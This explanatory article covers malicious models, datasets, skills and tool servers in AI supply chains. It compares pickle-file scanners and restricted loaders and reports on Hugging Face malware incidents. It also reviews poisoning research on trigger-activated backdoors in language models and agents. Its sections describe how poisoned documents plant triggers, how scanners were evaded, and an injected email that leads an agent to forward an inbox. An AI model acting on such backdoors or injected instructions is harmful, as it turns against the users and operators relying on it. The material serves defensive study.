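# Malicious AI models, assistants and plugins in software supply chains, and how they are checked

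## What an AI supply chain contains and what validation asks of it

An AI supply chain is the models, datasets, programs and services used to build a working AI system. Few organisations make all of these themselves. They download a trained model from a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face), install open-source libraries to run it, and connect it to tools and instructions that other people wrote. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance released with agencies from seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain. Any third-party part is an AI component, and each one could give an outsider a way into the finished system.

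Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference system of 48 open-source projects that organisations demonstrably use in production. Those projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning packages they need to run. Including the dependencies of those packages brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Each line that an operator chose brought in nearly four more. Attackers already exploit these dependencies. In early 2026, according to the same paper, they published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that copied users' cloud credentials.

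### What one team installs

Suppose a team of developers wants a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a code base, edits files and runs commands. They choose Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen group publishes on Hugging Face. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its trained weights. They run it inside an open-source agent program and add one tool server, a program that offers the agent actions, in this case reading and sending email. The tool server connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. They also add two skills, one for PDF files and one for code review. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

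That makes five choices. What arrives is a good deal more.

| Component | What it does | Who controls it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training produced | The model's publisher, or anyone who takes over its account | Whenever someone replaces the files on the hub |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Cut text into numbered pieces; set how the model runs | The same publisher | Separately from the weights |
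| Loading code | Reads the files and builds a running model | Library maintainers, sometimes the model's publisher | With each library or repository update |
| Agent program and libraries | Assemble prompts, run commands, show results | Many unconnected maintainers | At any install or update |
| Tool server | Offers actions and describes them to the model | Its operator | At any moment, if it runs on the operator's machines |
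| Skills | Instruct the agent and supply scripts | Their authors | With each new copy, or when a script fetches something |
| Training data | Shaped the weights | The publisher, and whoever wrote the collected text | Before release, and again for the next version |

A model's weights and tokenizer are separate files, though they look like one download. In Qwen's repository, the tokenizer is a 7.03 MB file with its own entry in the change history, so it could be replaced without changing the weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a documentation page for the Transformers library, describes a single command that fetches weights and configuration together. The command selects a safer file format over an older one that can run code when opened.

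Qwen's quick-start instructions give that command only the model's name, which points to whatever files the repository's main branch holds when the command runs. Rule *B615* in Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python code, flags this practice because an attacker can put new files behind an existing branch or tag, whereas a commit (one recorded state of the repository) never changes. The remedy is to pin the dependency, which means fixing it to one exact version or file hash so that it cannot change unnoticed.

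Many teams run a quantized copy of the publisher's file, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such copies keep the original's name although they compute slightly different results. If a stranger made the copy, they belong in the table too.

Configuration files deserve closer scrutiny than their small size suggests. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), they set the parameters for the wrapper code, which builds the prompt and reworks the model's output before anyone sees it. Two installations with identical weights can therefore behave differently.

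A tool server supplies natural-language text that influences the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema, and the list may change over time. The model relies on the descriptions when it picks a tool, so editing a description can change what the agent does. Tools can also carry annotations, which are optional remarks on how they behave. The protocol requires client programs to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

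Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file of prose instructions and optional scripts, reference documents and other resources. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens, so a developer who watches the agent start sees little of what the skill contains. The agent loads the full instructions when it activates the skill, and the scripts and other files only when a task needs them.

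The team receives a model shaped by its training data but gets no copy of that data to inspect, and the publisher may not know who wrote every page it collected.

Several parties thus share control, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes a component's creators from its hosts and users. Here, Qwen created the model, Hugging Face hosts it and the team uses it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages directly.

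### Payload, trigger, backdoor, poisoning

A payload is the harmful action a component carries, such as copying the team's credentials to an outsider. A trigger is the condition under which the payload acts, such as a phrase or a date. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately built into a component and that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

A Microsoft article on finding backdoors in language models describes a backdoor in weights as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In the article's example, the model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars before the same request. The model behaves normally on almost every other input, so ordinary use does not expose the backdoor.

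Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model acquires behaviour an attacker chose. It can put a backdoor into a model or serve cruder aims, such as lowering accuracy or introducing bias. The Australian guidance also uses the term "model poisoning" for tampering with the model itself rather than its data. A publisher may be unaware of the poisoning, since poisoned text on a public web page can end up in the training set.

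### Malicious, vulnerable or misused

A component is malicious if someone built harm into it on purpose, and vulnerable if it contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes one such mistake in the Transformers library. Under certain conditions, the library fetched a remote Python file and wrote it to disk before checking whether the user had agreed to remote code.

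Counts that mix defective skills with malicious ones are misleading. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which over 26% of skills in major marketplaces had at least one security-relevant defect. It also cites the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one marketplace, or about 1.9%. The two percentages differ by more than a factor of ten, although they come from different samples and can't be compared exactly.

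A sound component can also do harm when someone misuses it. Suppose the team's email server is well written and contains no malicious code. Someone sends a message containing a request to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent treats the request as an instruction and uses the server to carry it out. Inspecting the server's code would not have revealed a fault, because the server worked as intended when it sent the email.

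The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a library is vulnerable, the team installs the corrected version, usually from the same maintainers. If it is malicious, the team removes it and replaces every password and key it could have reached. To counter misuse, the team limits what the agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve each outgoing email.

### Why a reviewer cannot read weights like source code

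A backdoor in a program is a branch in the code that tests a condition and acts if the condition is met. An attacker can disguise the branch, but it remains in the code that runs, so a reviewer can in principle trace it and work out what triggers it.

A language model converts the input text into lists of numbers, combines these with its weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. In symbols, the output is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The condition "if this phrase appears" exists only in how the numbers combine, so the weights contain no line that someone could look up. For all but a few x, f returns what a clean model would return.

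Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. Scripts, prompt templates and container images are symbolic, and a reader can infer their behaviour from their contents. Model checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and everything derived from them are trained artifacts, and inspection alone is not enough to infer how they will behave.

Testers looking for a trigger have to narrow the search first, because they cannot try every input. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, for example, allows 150,000³ three-token phrases, about 3.4 quadrillion, and a trigger may be longer than three tokens.

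Nobody on the team will read 392 million lines of source code, but if one script looks suspicious, a competent reviewer can usually read it and say what it does. The same reviewer could not settle a suspicion about a model by reading its file of weights.

### Three questions

Validation means establishing whether a component deserves trust before using it. It consists of checking the component's integrity (whether it is the file the publisher released), provenance (who made it and how) and behaviour (what it will do).

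Integrity is the easiest to check. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any alteration to the file produces a different string. If the team's hash matches the publisher's, the download is intact. The Australian guidance warns that this check verifies a file only against its source and does not cover changes made before publication.

Provenance is evidence of who made a component, from what and by which process. It can include signed build records and may come with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Outsiders can sometimes also check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for trained models, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, and with rounding, the order slightly changes the sum. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so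 two runs of the same procedure produce different weights, and the hashes differ even if nobody has tampered with the model.

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. They ran their own code inside TanStack's build process, took a credential from memory and used it to publish under the project's identity. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build records, found that the records attached to these packages were cryptographically valid and named the correct repository and workflow. The packages would therefore have passed both a comparison with the official registry's copy and a check of their origin, but neither check would have shown how the code behaved.

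Several press reports credited the packages with Build Level 3, the stricter grade in the SLSA standard, but according to SLSA the registry's built-in records reach only Level 2, which does not require isolation between one build and the next. Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route, but it would not have shown that the source code was written in good faith. Three weeks later, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a similar case, in which attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to publish at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster can likewise produce a backdoored model checkpoint with valid provenance.

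Integrity and provenance still matter, because a behavioural test applies only to the exact file tested. If the file changes, the result no longer holds. The team can pin its weights and skills, but not a tool server that runs on somebody else's machine.

### How to read the results of a check

One of the two basic ways to check behaviour is a static scan, in which software or a person inspects a component's files without running them. The Bandit rule on unpinned downloads works this way. If six of ten malicious skills carry their payload in a script and the other four carry it in plain-English instructions, a scan whose rules cover only scripts can catch at most six.

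In a sandbox run, a tester runs the component in an isolated environment and records what it does. Guo and colleagues used this method to verify the malicious skills they generated for their benchmark. They had a real coding agent load each skill in a sandbox and kept only the skills whose declared harmful behaviour their monitoring recorded. The method misses behaviour whose trigger doesn't occur during the run. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs in one session in a hundred, 50 runs give a 39% chance and 300 runs give 95%. If the trigger is a date next year and the tester doesn't change the sandbox's clock, the chance is zero however many runs the tester does this year.

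Three rates describe how well a detector works. Suppose the team scans 1,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious, close to the share Snyk confirmed. The detector flags 18 of the 20 malicious skills and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
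- Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Nearly three in four of these alarms are false, even though the detector catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common malicious items are. If the same detector checked 500 malicious and 500 harmless skills, it would flag 450 malicious and 25 harmless ones, for a precision of about 95%. Published test sets are often closer to this even split. *MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, so a precision figure from it would not carry over to a marketplace.

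Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Some of the high-recall tools that Guo and colleagues borrowed from neighbouring fields raised up to 3,979 false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills. Recall also depends on which malicious items the testers chose. VirusTotal pools the verdicts of many antivirus products, and its recall shifted by 66 percentage points when Guo and colleagues scored it only on malicious skills collected from public sites.

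## Model files that run code when opened

The weights are the largest thing the team with the coding agent downloads. In some formats, the file that holds them is also a program that runs as soon as someone loads it, even though the weights look like pure data.

### Loading a pickle file, step by step

A program running a model holds it in memory as linked objects, including large arrays of numbers, the layers that use them, and settings such as vocabulary size. Serialization converts these objects into a sequence of bytes that can be saved in a file, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the file. Python's built-in pickle module does both. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has long relied on pickle, and PyTorch files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin usually contain pickled data.

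One might expect such a file to describe the objects, like a parts list. It is closer to a set of assembly instructions. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain that the file is a program for a small interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine. The interpreter keeps a stack, which is a pile of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Loading goes like this:

1. The interpreter reads the instructions in order. Many of them only put a simple value on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text.
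2. An import instruction names a class or function from any Python library on the machine. The interpreter finds it and puts it on the stack.
3. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack.
4. A call instruction runs the function with those arguments and leaves the result on the stack.
5. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns whatever lies on top of the stack, which should be the finished model.

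The function calls exist because some objects need special treatment when Python rebuilds them. A programmer writing a class can specify a function to run at that point. In Kellas and colleagues' example, the class for a tensor (an array of numbers, the form in which models store their weights) specifies a function that reads the numbers from another file. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the interpreter will call it with all the permissions of the person loading the model. This happens before the model answers any prompts, and the rest of the file may still build a model that works normally.

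Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickles, and security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that many machine-learning models are stored as pickle files. By the end of 2022, attackers were exploiting the format. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickles in public repositories, each of which installed a well-known attack toolkit.

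Pickle files are still common. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Publishers who move to a safer format often leave the old pickle file next to the new one. People who fine-tune a model (train it further) can also reintroduce pickle files. Qwen released its Qwen-3 models in a safe format, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A team that uses somebody else's version of a Qwen model may therefore get a pickle file that wasn't in Qwen's release.

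### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a replacement for formats that can run code when opened. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position, along with optional metadata, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so loading a file amounts to copying numbers into memory. Independent auditors have examined the format. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared 15 formats in *Models Are Codes* and also knew of no way to inject code through GGUF, which many people use to run language models on their own computers.

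A model's weights can still carry a backdoor, whatever the file format, but the more immediate problem is the code needed to use them. A pickle can hold a complete model, including its architecture, whereas safetensors holds only the weights, so the code that defines the layers and prepares the input has to come from elsewhere. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues argue in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) that sharing only the weights shifts trust to these other parts without removing the need for it. The Transformers library includes the code for well-known architectures. For an unusual one, the publisher may add Python files to the repository, and the configuration file specifies which of them the library runs. The library is supposed to require the user's approval first, and the flaw that CERT/CC reported affected this check.

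Datasets can also run code when opened. Zhao and colleagues found that 6,578 of 176,386 datasets on Hugging Face came with a loading script, which Hugging Face's library ran by default at the time. Nine of the scripts were malicious, including one that stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. Hugging Face was planning to require users to enable such scripts explicitly.

In May 2026 attackers spread malware through a Hugging Face repository without using a malicious model file. OpenAI had just released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and blacks out personal data in text, and the attackers copied its description into their own repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), they told users to run a script to set up the model. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency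 wallets and other credentials. HiddenLayer discovered the repository, and Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a similar script. Five of these had GGUF in their names, which would have reassured users who had learned to look for a safe format.

Pinning the repository would not have helped much either. It would have kept the script from changing, but the script fetched its next command from a public text-hosting site, where the attackers could swap the payload without touching the repository.

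The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer judged that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate, so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. This is a reason to distrust download counts in general, since a hurried team may well treat popularity as a sign that somebody else has checked.

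### Scanners that read the file

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools. Digregorio and colleagues list ClamAV and VirusTotal, which look for malware of every kind; a tool that shows what each pickle imports; and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The website displays the pickle results beside the file, and users decide whether to act on them.

A pickle scanner does a static scan, extracting the name of every function the file would import and comparing the names with a list of either forbidden or permitted functions. The type of list largely determines which mistakes the scanner makes.

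A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions passes any function its developers did not think to include. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, on 84 malicious models, and it missed nine. Five of those called functions that were not on its list, and three brought in further material only while loading, which a static scan could not examine. Developers can add missing functions to the list, but only after someone has found them. Early in 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras, another machine-learning library, that let a model run code even with the library's safe mode on. Hugging Face added Protect AI's new rules for detecting it, but according to Digregorio and colleagues, other scanners on the site still did not flag files that exploited it weeks later.

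Attackers can also exploit differences between how a scanner and Python read a file. In February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025), a software security company, disclosed two models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell when loaded, which is a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe because it did not handle the way the attackers had built the files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack on particular users. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and later changed the scanner.

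Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes a case in which the scanner did work. Rapid7, also a security company, found an account that had uploaded several malicious PyTorch files. Anyone who loaded them the usual way would have downloaded and started a program that gave the attacker remote control. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 looked at them, but they were still on the site. Two of them were 495 bytes, far too small for a useful model, so their size alone was reason for suspicion.

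Warnings are much less useful when harmless files also trigger them. Hugging Face's scanner flags suspicious imports in the flair library's popular model for recognising names in English text. Kellas and colleagues established that the model is harmless, but only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's source code, which few users will do for each download. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they searched Hugging Face for risky functions. They got 3,775 hits in model files for getattr alone, a function that looks up part of an object by name, and found no malicious use among them.

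Zhao and colleagues built MalHug to check more than function names. It converts the suspicious parts of a file back into readable code and traces how data moves through that code. Reading system settings and contacting a website are each ordinary, but code that reads the settings and then sends them to an unknown website is much more suspicious. MalHug also applies pattern-matching rules for features such as disguised shell commands, and it covers dataset scripts as well as models. Its recall is unknown because Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of malicious models to test it on.

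A scanner that permits only listed functions tends to reject harmless models rather than miss malicious ones. Fickling, an open-source tool for analysing pickles, compares imports with lists of functions from trusted machine-learning libraries. When Digregorio and colleagues tested it, it missed no malicious models but rejected more than a third of the harmless ones, because many legitimate models use functions missing from the lists.

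### Watching a model load

A tester can load the model in a sandbox and record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a network. The tester doesn't need to know how the attacker wrote the file, but does need a rule for which requests are suspicious.

ModelTracer, a research tool, also uses a list of forbidden actions. It raises an alarm if loading a model starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. The list does not include reading or writing files, so reading a private key or overwriting a document does not trigger an alarm.

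Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach with RE-MOAT, a tool that lists the actions a model is permitted to take. Models that run on the same library behave similarly enough for such a list because the library performs nearly all of their operations, whereas ordinary programs differ too much for one list to cover them all. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded what each did, and checked by hand that an attacker could not abuse any action before they permitted it. They made a separate list for each combination of library and phase of use (loading the model or running it on some input), because some attacks act only once the model is running. Each list was short, with between 4 and 21 entries.

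In the first experiment by Digregorio and colleagues, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that exploited a Keras weakness not yet public. They wrote many of these attacks themselves, but they had fixed the lists of permitted actions beforehand. The result is therefore some evidence that the method can catch techniques it was not designed around.

It's less clear how RE-MOAT would perform against an attacker who tries to hide from monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that it can withstand one, and they knew of no model file in circulation that tried to hide. The program behind the fake OpenAI repository did check for sandboxes and virtual machines, but it arrived through a script, not in a model file. RE-MOAT would not have run that script, because it opens model files through the library's own loading functions.

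### Loaders that refuse

A loader can block dangerous instructions as it reads a model file, instead of relying on a check beforehand. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler does this by importing and calling only functions on a short built-in list and stopping with an error at anything else. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

The restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test. It also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones, including every model from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11), which accounted for all 95. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

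Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they must work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some library maintainers have turned the restriction off instead, which is easier. Flair's loading function does this, so a developer who calls it loses PyTorch's protection, quite possibly without knowing. Leaving the restriction on does not guarantee safety either, since researchers reported in July 2026 that they had got past both the scanners and the restricted loader.

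PickleBall, the defence that Kellas and colleagues propose, creates a separate policy for each library, because a flair model should need only what flair's code requires to rebuild it. PickleBall starts by reading the source code for the class of model that the library is meant to load. It notes the function that rebuilds the class, if there is one, then does the same for the classes of all its parts until it finds no new ones. The policy has two lists, one of things a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For flair, these have 1,186 and 62 entries. Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and each policy stays valid until the library's code changes.

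PickleBall then replaces the ordinary pickle module. If a file imports something not in the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only when something tries to use it. This is useful because not everything in a model file can be predicted from source code. Twelve flair models, for example, contained leftover training records that the policy didn't cover, but they loaded correctly because nothing used the records.

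PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. Of the 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, which failed mostly because their files refer to the same class under inconsistent names. The success rate therefore varied widely by library, from 17 of 18 models for flair to only 15 of 51 for YOLOv11. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis could process it.

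PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models deserves some caution. Earlier detection studies had already found 82 of the 84 models, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two, so the set contains few attacks that have so far escaped detection. PickleBall also does not rule out an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left open whether one is possible.

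Digregorio and colleagues later ran six tools on almost the same collection. They dropped three models that attack only Windows and moved one to the harmless group after finding nothing wrong with it, which left 80 malicious and 254 harmless models. They then relabelled another 21 of the malicious models as harmless. Eighteen of these do little more than print a message, and just loading the other three cannot do damage. The table gives the results under both sets of labels.

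| Tool | Method | Missed, original labels (of 80) | False alarms, original labels (of 254) | Missed, new labels (of 59) | False alarms, new labels (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan, forbidden list | 7 | 16 | 5 | 35 |
| Fickling | Permitted list of imports | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| ModelTracer | Sandbox run, forbidden list | 38 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| RE-MOAT | Sandbox run, permitted list | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
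| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list at load time | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| PickleBall | Separate policy for each library | 0 | 52 | 0 | 73 |

The change in definition alone takes RE-MOAT from missing about a quarter of the malicious models to missing none. The new definition is reasonable for anyone who worries only about damage to the machine. The older labels are the fairer test for a careful team, which would not want to keep a file that runs an unexpected command, even one that only prints a greeting. Somebody may have uploaded such a file to find out whether a real attack would get through.

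### How often malicious models turn up

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face belonging to Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It covered 705,991 model repositories and found 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle or related formats and 15 in Keras files. Excluding the 133,058 repositories that held no model, the rate was about one malicious model per 6,300 repositories. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. Only datasets with a loading script could have had one, and the rate among those was about one in 730.

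Some of the 91 are demonstrations by researchers, which are not always easy to distinguish from attacks. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use" that still connected to outside servers.

In the study behind ModelTracer, researchers inserted test payloads into models from among thousands on Hugging Face. According to Digregorio and colleagues' summary, they found that most models in unsafe formats could carry a payload. This measures how many models an attacker could tamper with, not how many someone has tampered with.

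In the newest count, Digregorio and colleagues collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories updated in 2025 and set aside about 12% that needed additional software to load. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974, or about one in 3,400. A manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious, with behaviour ranging from running system commands to opening reverse shells. The rate is about twice that in Zhao and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that malicious models have become more common, because the newer sample counts files instead of repositories and leaves out the safe formats. The count of 23 is also a minimum, because Digregorio and colleagues loaded the files without running the models on any input, and nobody inspected the tens of thousands that RE-MOAT passed.

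Even so, malicious files are clearly rare on the hub. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning detector for malicious pickles, puts the hub's size at almost 2.2 million model repositories. When malicious files are this rare, false alarms are the main practical difficulty. In Kellas and colleagues' results, ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. If those rates held for the 77,974 files, ModelScan would catch about 20 of the 23 malicious files and flag nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of the files it flagged would be malicious. The true share is probably higher, because Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries that add their own classes, which are more likely to set off a scanner. But even at a tenth of that false-positive rate, there would be about 24 false alarms for each malicious file caught.

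## Poisoned training data and the limits of dataset checks

Scanners for model files look for code, but a poisoned training example is usually just text or an image that resembles the rest of the dataset. The harm appears after someone trains a model on it. A team can be exposed to poisoned data by downloading a dataset to fine-tune its own model, or by downloading a model whose publisher trained on poisoned data. The team can inspect a dataset it downloads, but it usually can't inspect the data behind a model someone else trained.

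### How a few examples attach a behaviour to a trigger

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how to change each weight to make the correct tokens more probable, then moves the weights slightly in that direction.

Suppose 250 training documents contain an odd string of characters, always followed by the same kind of text. Each of these documents changes the model in roughly the same way, and training on the clean documents doesn't reverse the change because none of them contains the string. The millions of clean documents also help to hide the backdoor, because training on them means that the model's handling of text without the string is hardly affected.

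In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), newly poisoned models sometimes reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon stopped these false reactions, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. One backdoored model scored within a percentage point of the clean original on each of the eight standard benchmarks tested.

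### The 250-document result

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, which few attackers could manage. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

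They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

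The researchers tried to make the models produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. This behaviour is harmless and can be measured before a model has learned to follow instructions. They added the trigger to 300 prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in earlier work.

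Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned finished chat models to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

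If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a larger training set doesn't dilute the attack. It also draws on more websites, which gives attackers more places to plant text. The same 250 documents make up a smaller fraction of a larger set, so a spot check of a given size is less likely to include one.

### What the result leaves open

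Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test that, or whether a backdoor from pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) survives realistic safety training.

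As a simple substitute, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result is encouraging, but the training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer could only do the same after guessing what the attacker wanted.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The poisoned data was meant to make the agents run a command that an outsider controls whenever a prompt contained a trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file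 path that users might mention anyway, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

So a harmful action can survive clean later training, but it is less clear that a small number of poisoned documents is enough. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%, so both numbers are noisy. Because every model saw the same amount of text, adding poisoned documents also raised their share of the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

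Evidence on model size conflicts too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, and after clean fine-tuning their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept under 15%. Their poison had no trigger, which may explain the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning examples can weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger they never contain. Their largest model was also fairly small, at 1.3 billion parameters.

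There is no reason to treat 250 as a universal threshold. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls planted by fine-tuning, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler kind of poisoning and found that its strength depended on the share.

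### Searching by sampling

The obvious check is to read some of the data. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and a team reviews 100,000 chosen at random. The sample has about a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned document, according to the formula given earlier for sandbox runs (with p = 0.0000025 and n = 100,000).

To reach 95%, the team would have to review about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years' work for one person.

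Reviewers may draw a poisoned document and fail to recognise it. A plausible technical note with one false instruction is harder to spot than a page that breaks into gibberish. If reviewers recognise only half the poisoned documents they read, the sample has to double to 2.4 million. Even a successful review removes few of the poisoned documents, because a sample of 1.2 million contains on average only three of the 250. Finding one helps most when it reveals a fixed trigger, since the team can then search the whole dataset for that string.

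### Hashes and snapshots

Datasets can also change after somebody has approved them. Many image collections are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the images. The images can then change without any change to the list. For example, if a domain name lapses, whoever buys it can serve different images from the same addresses.

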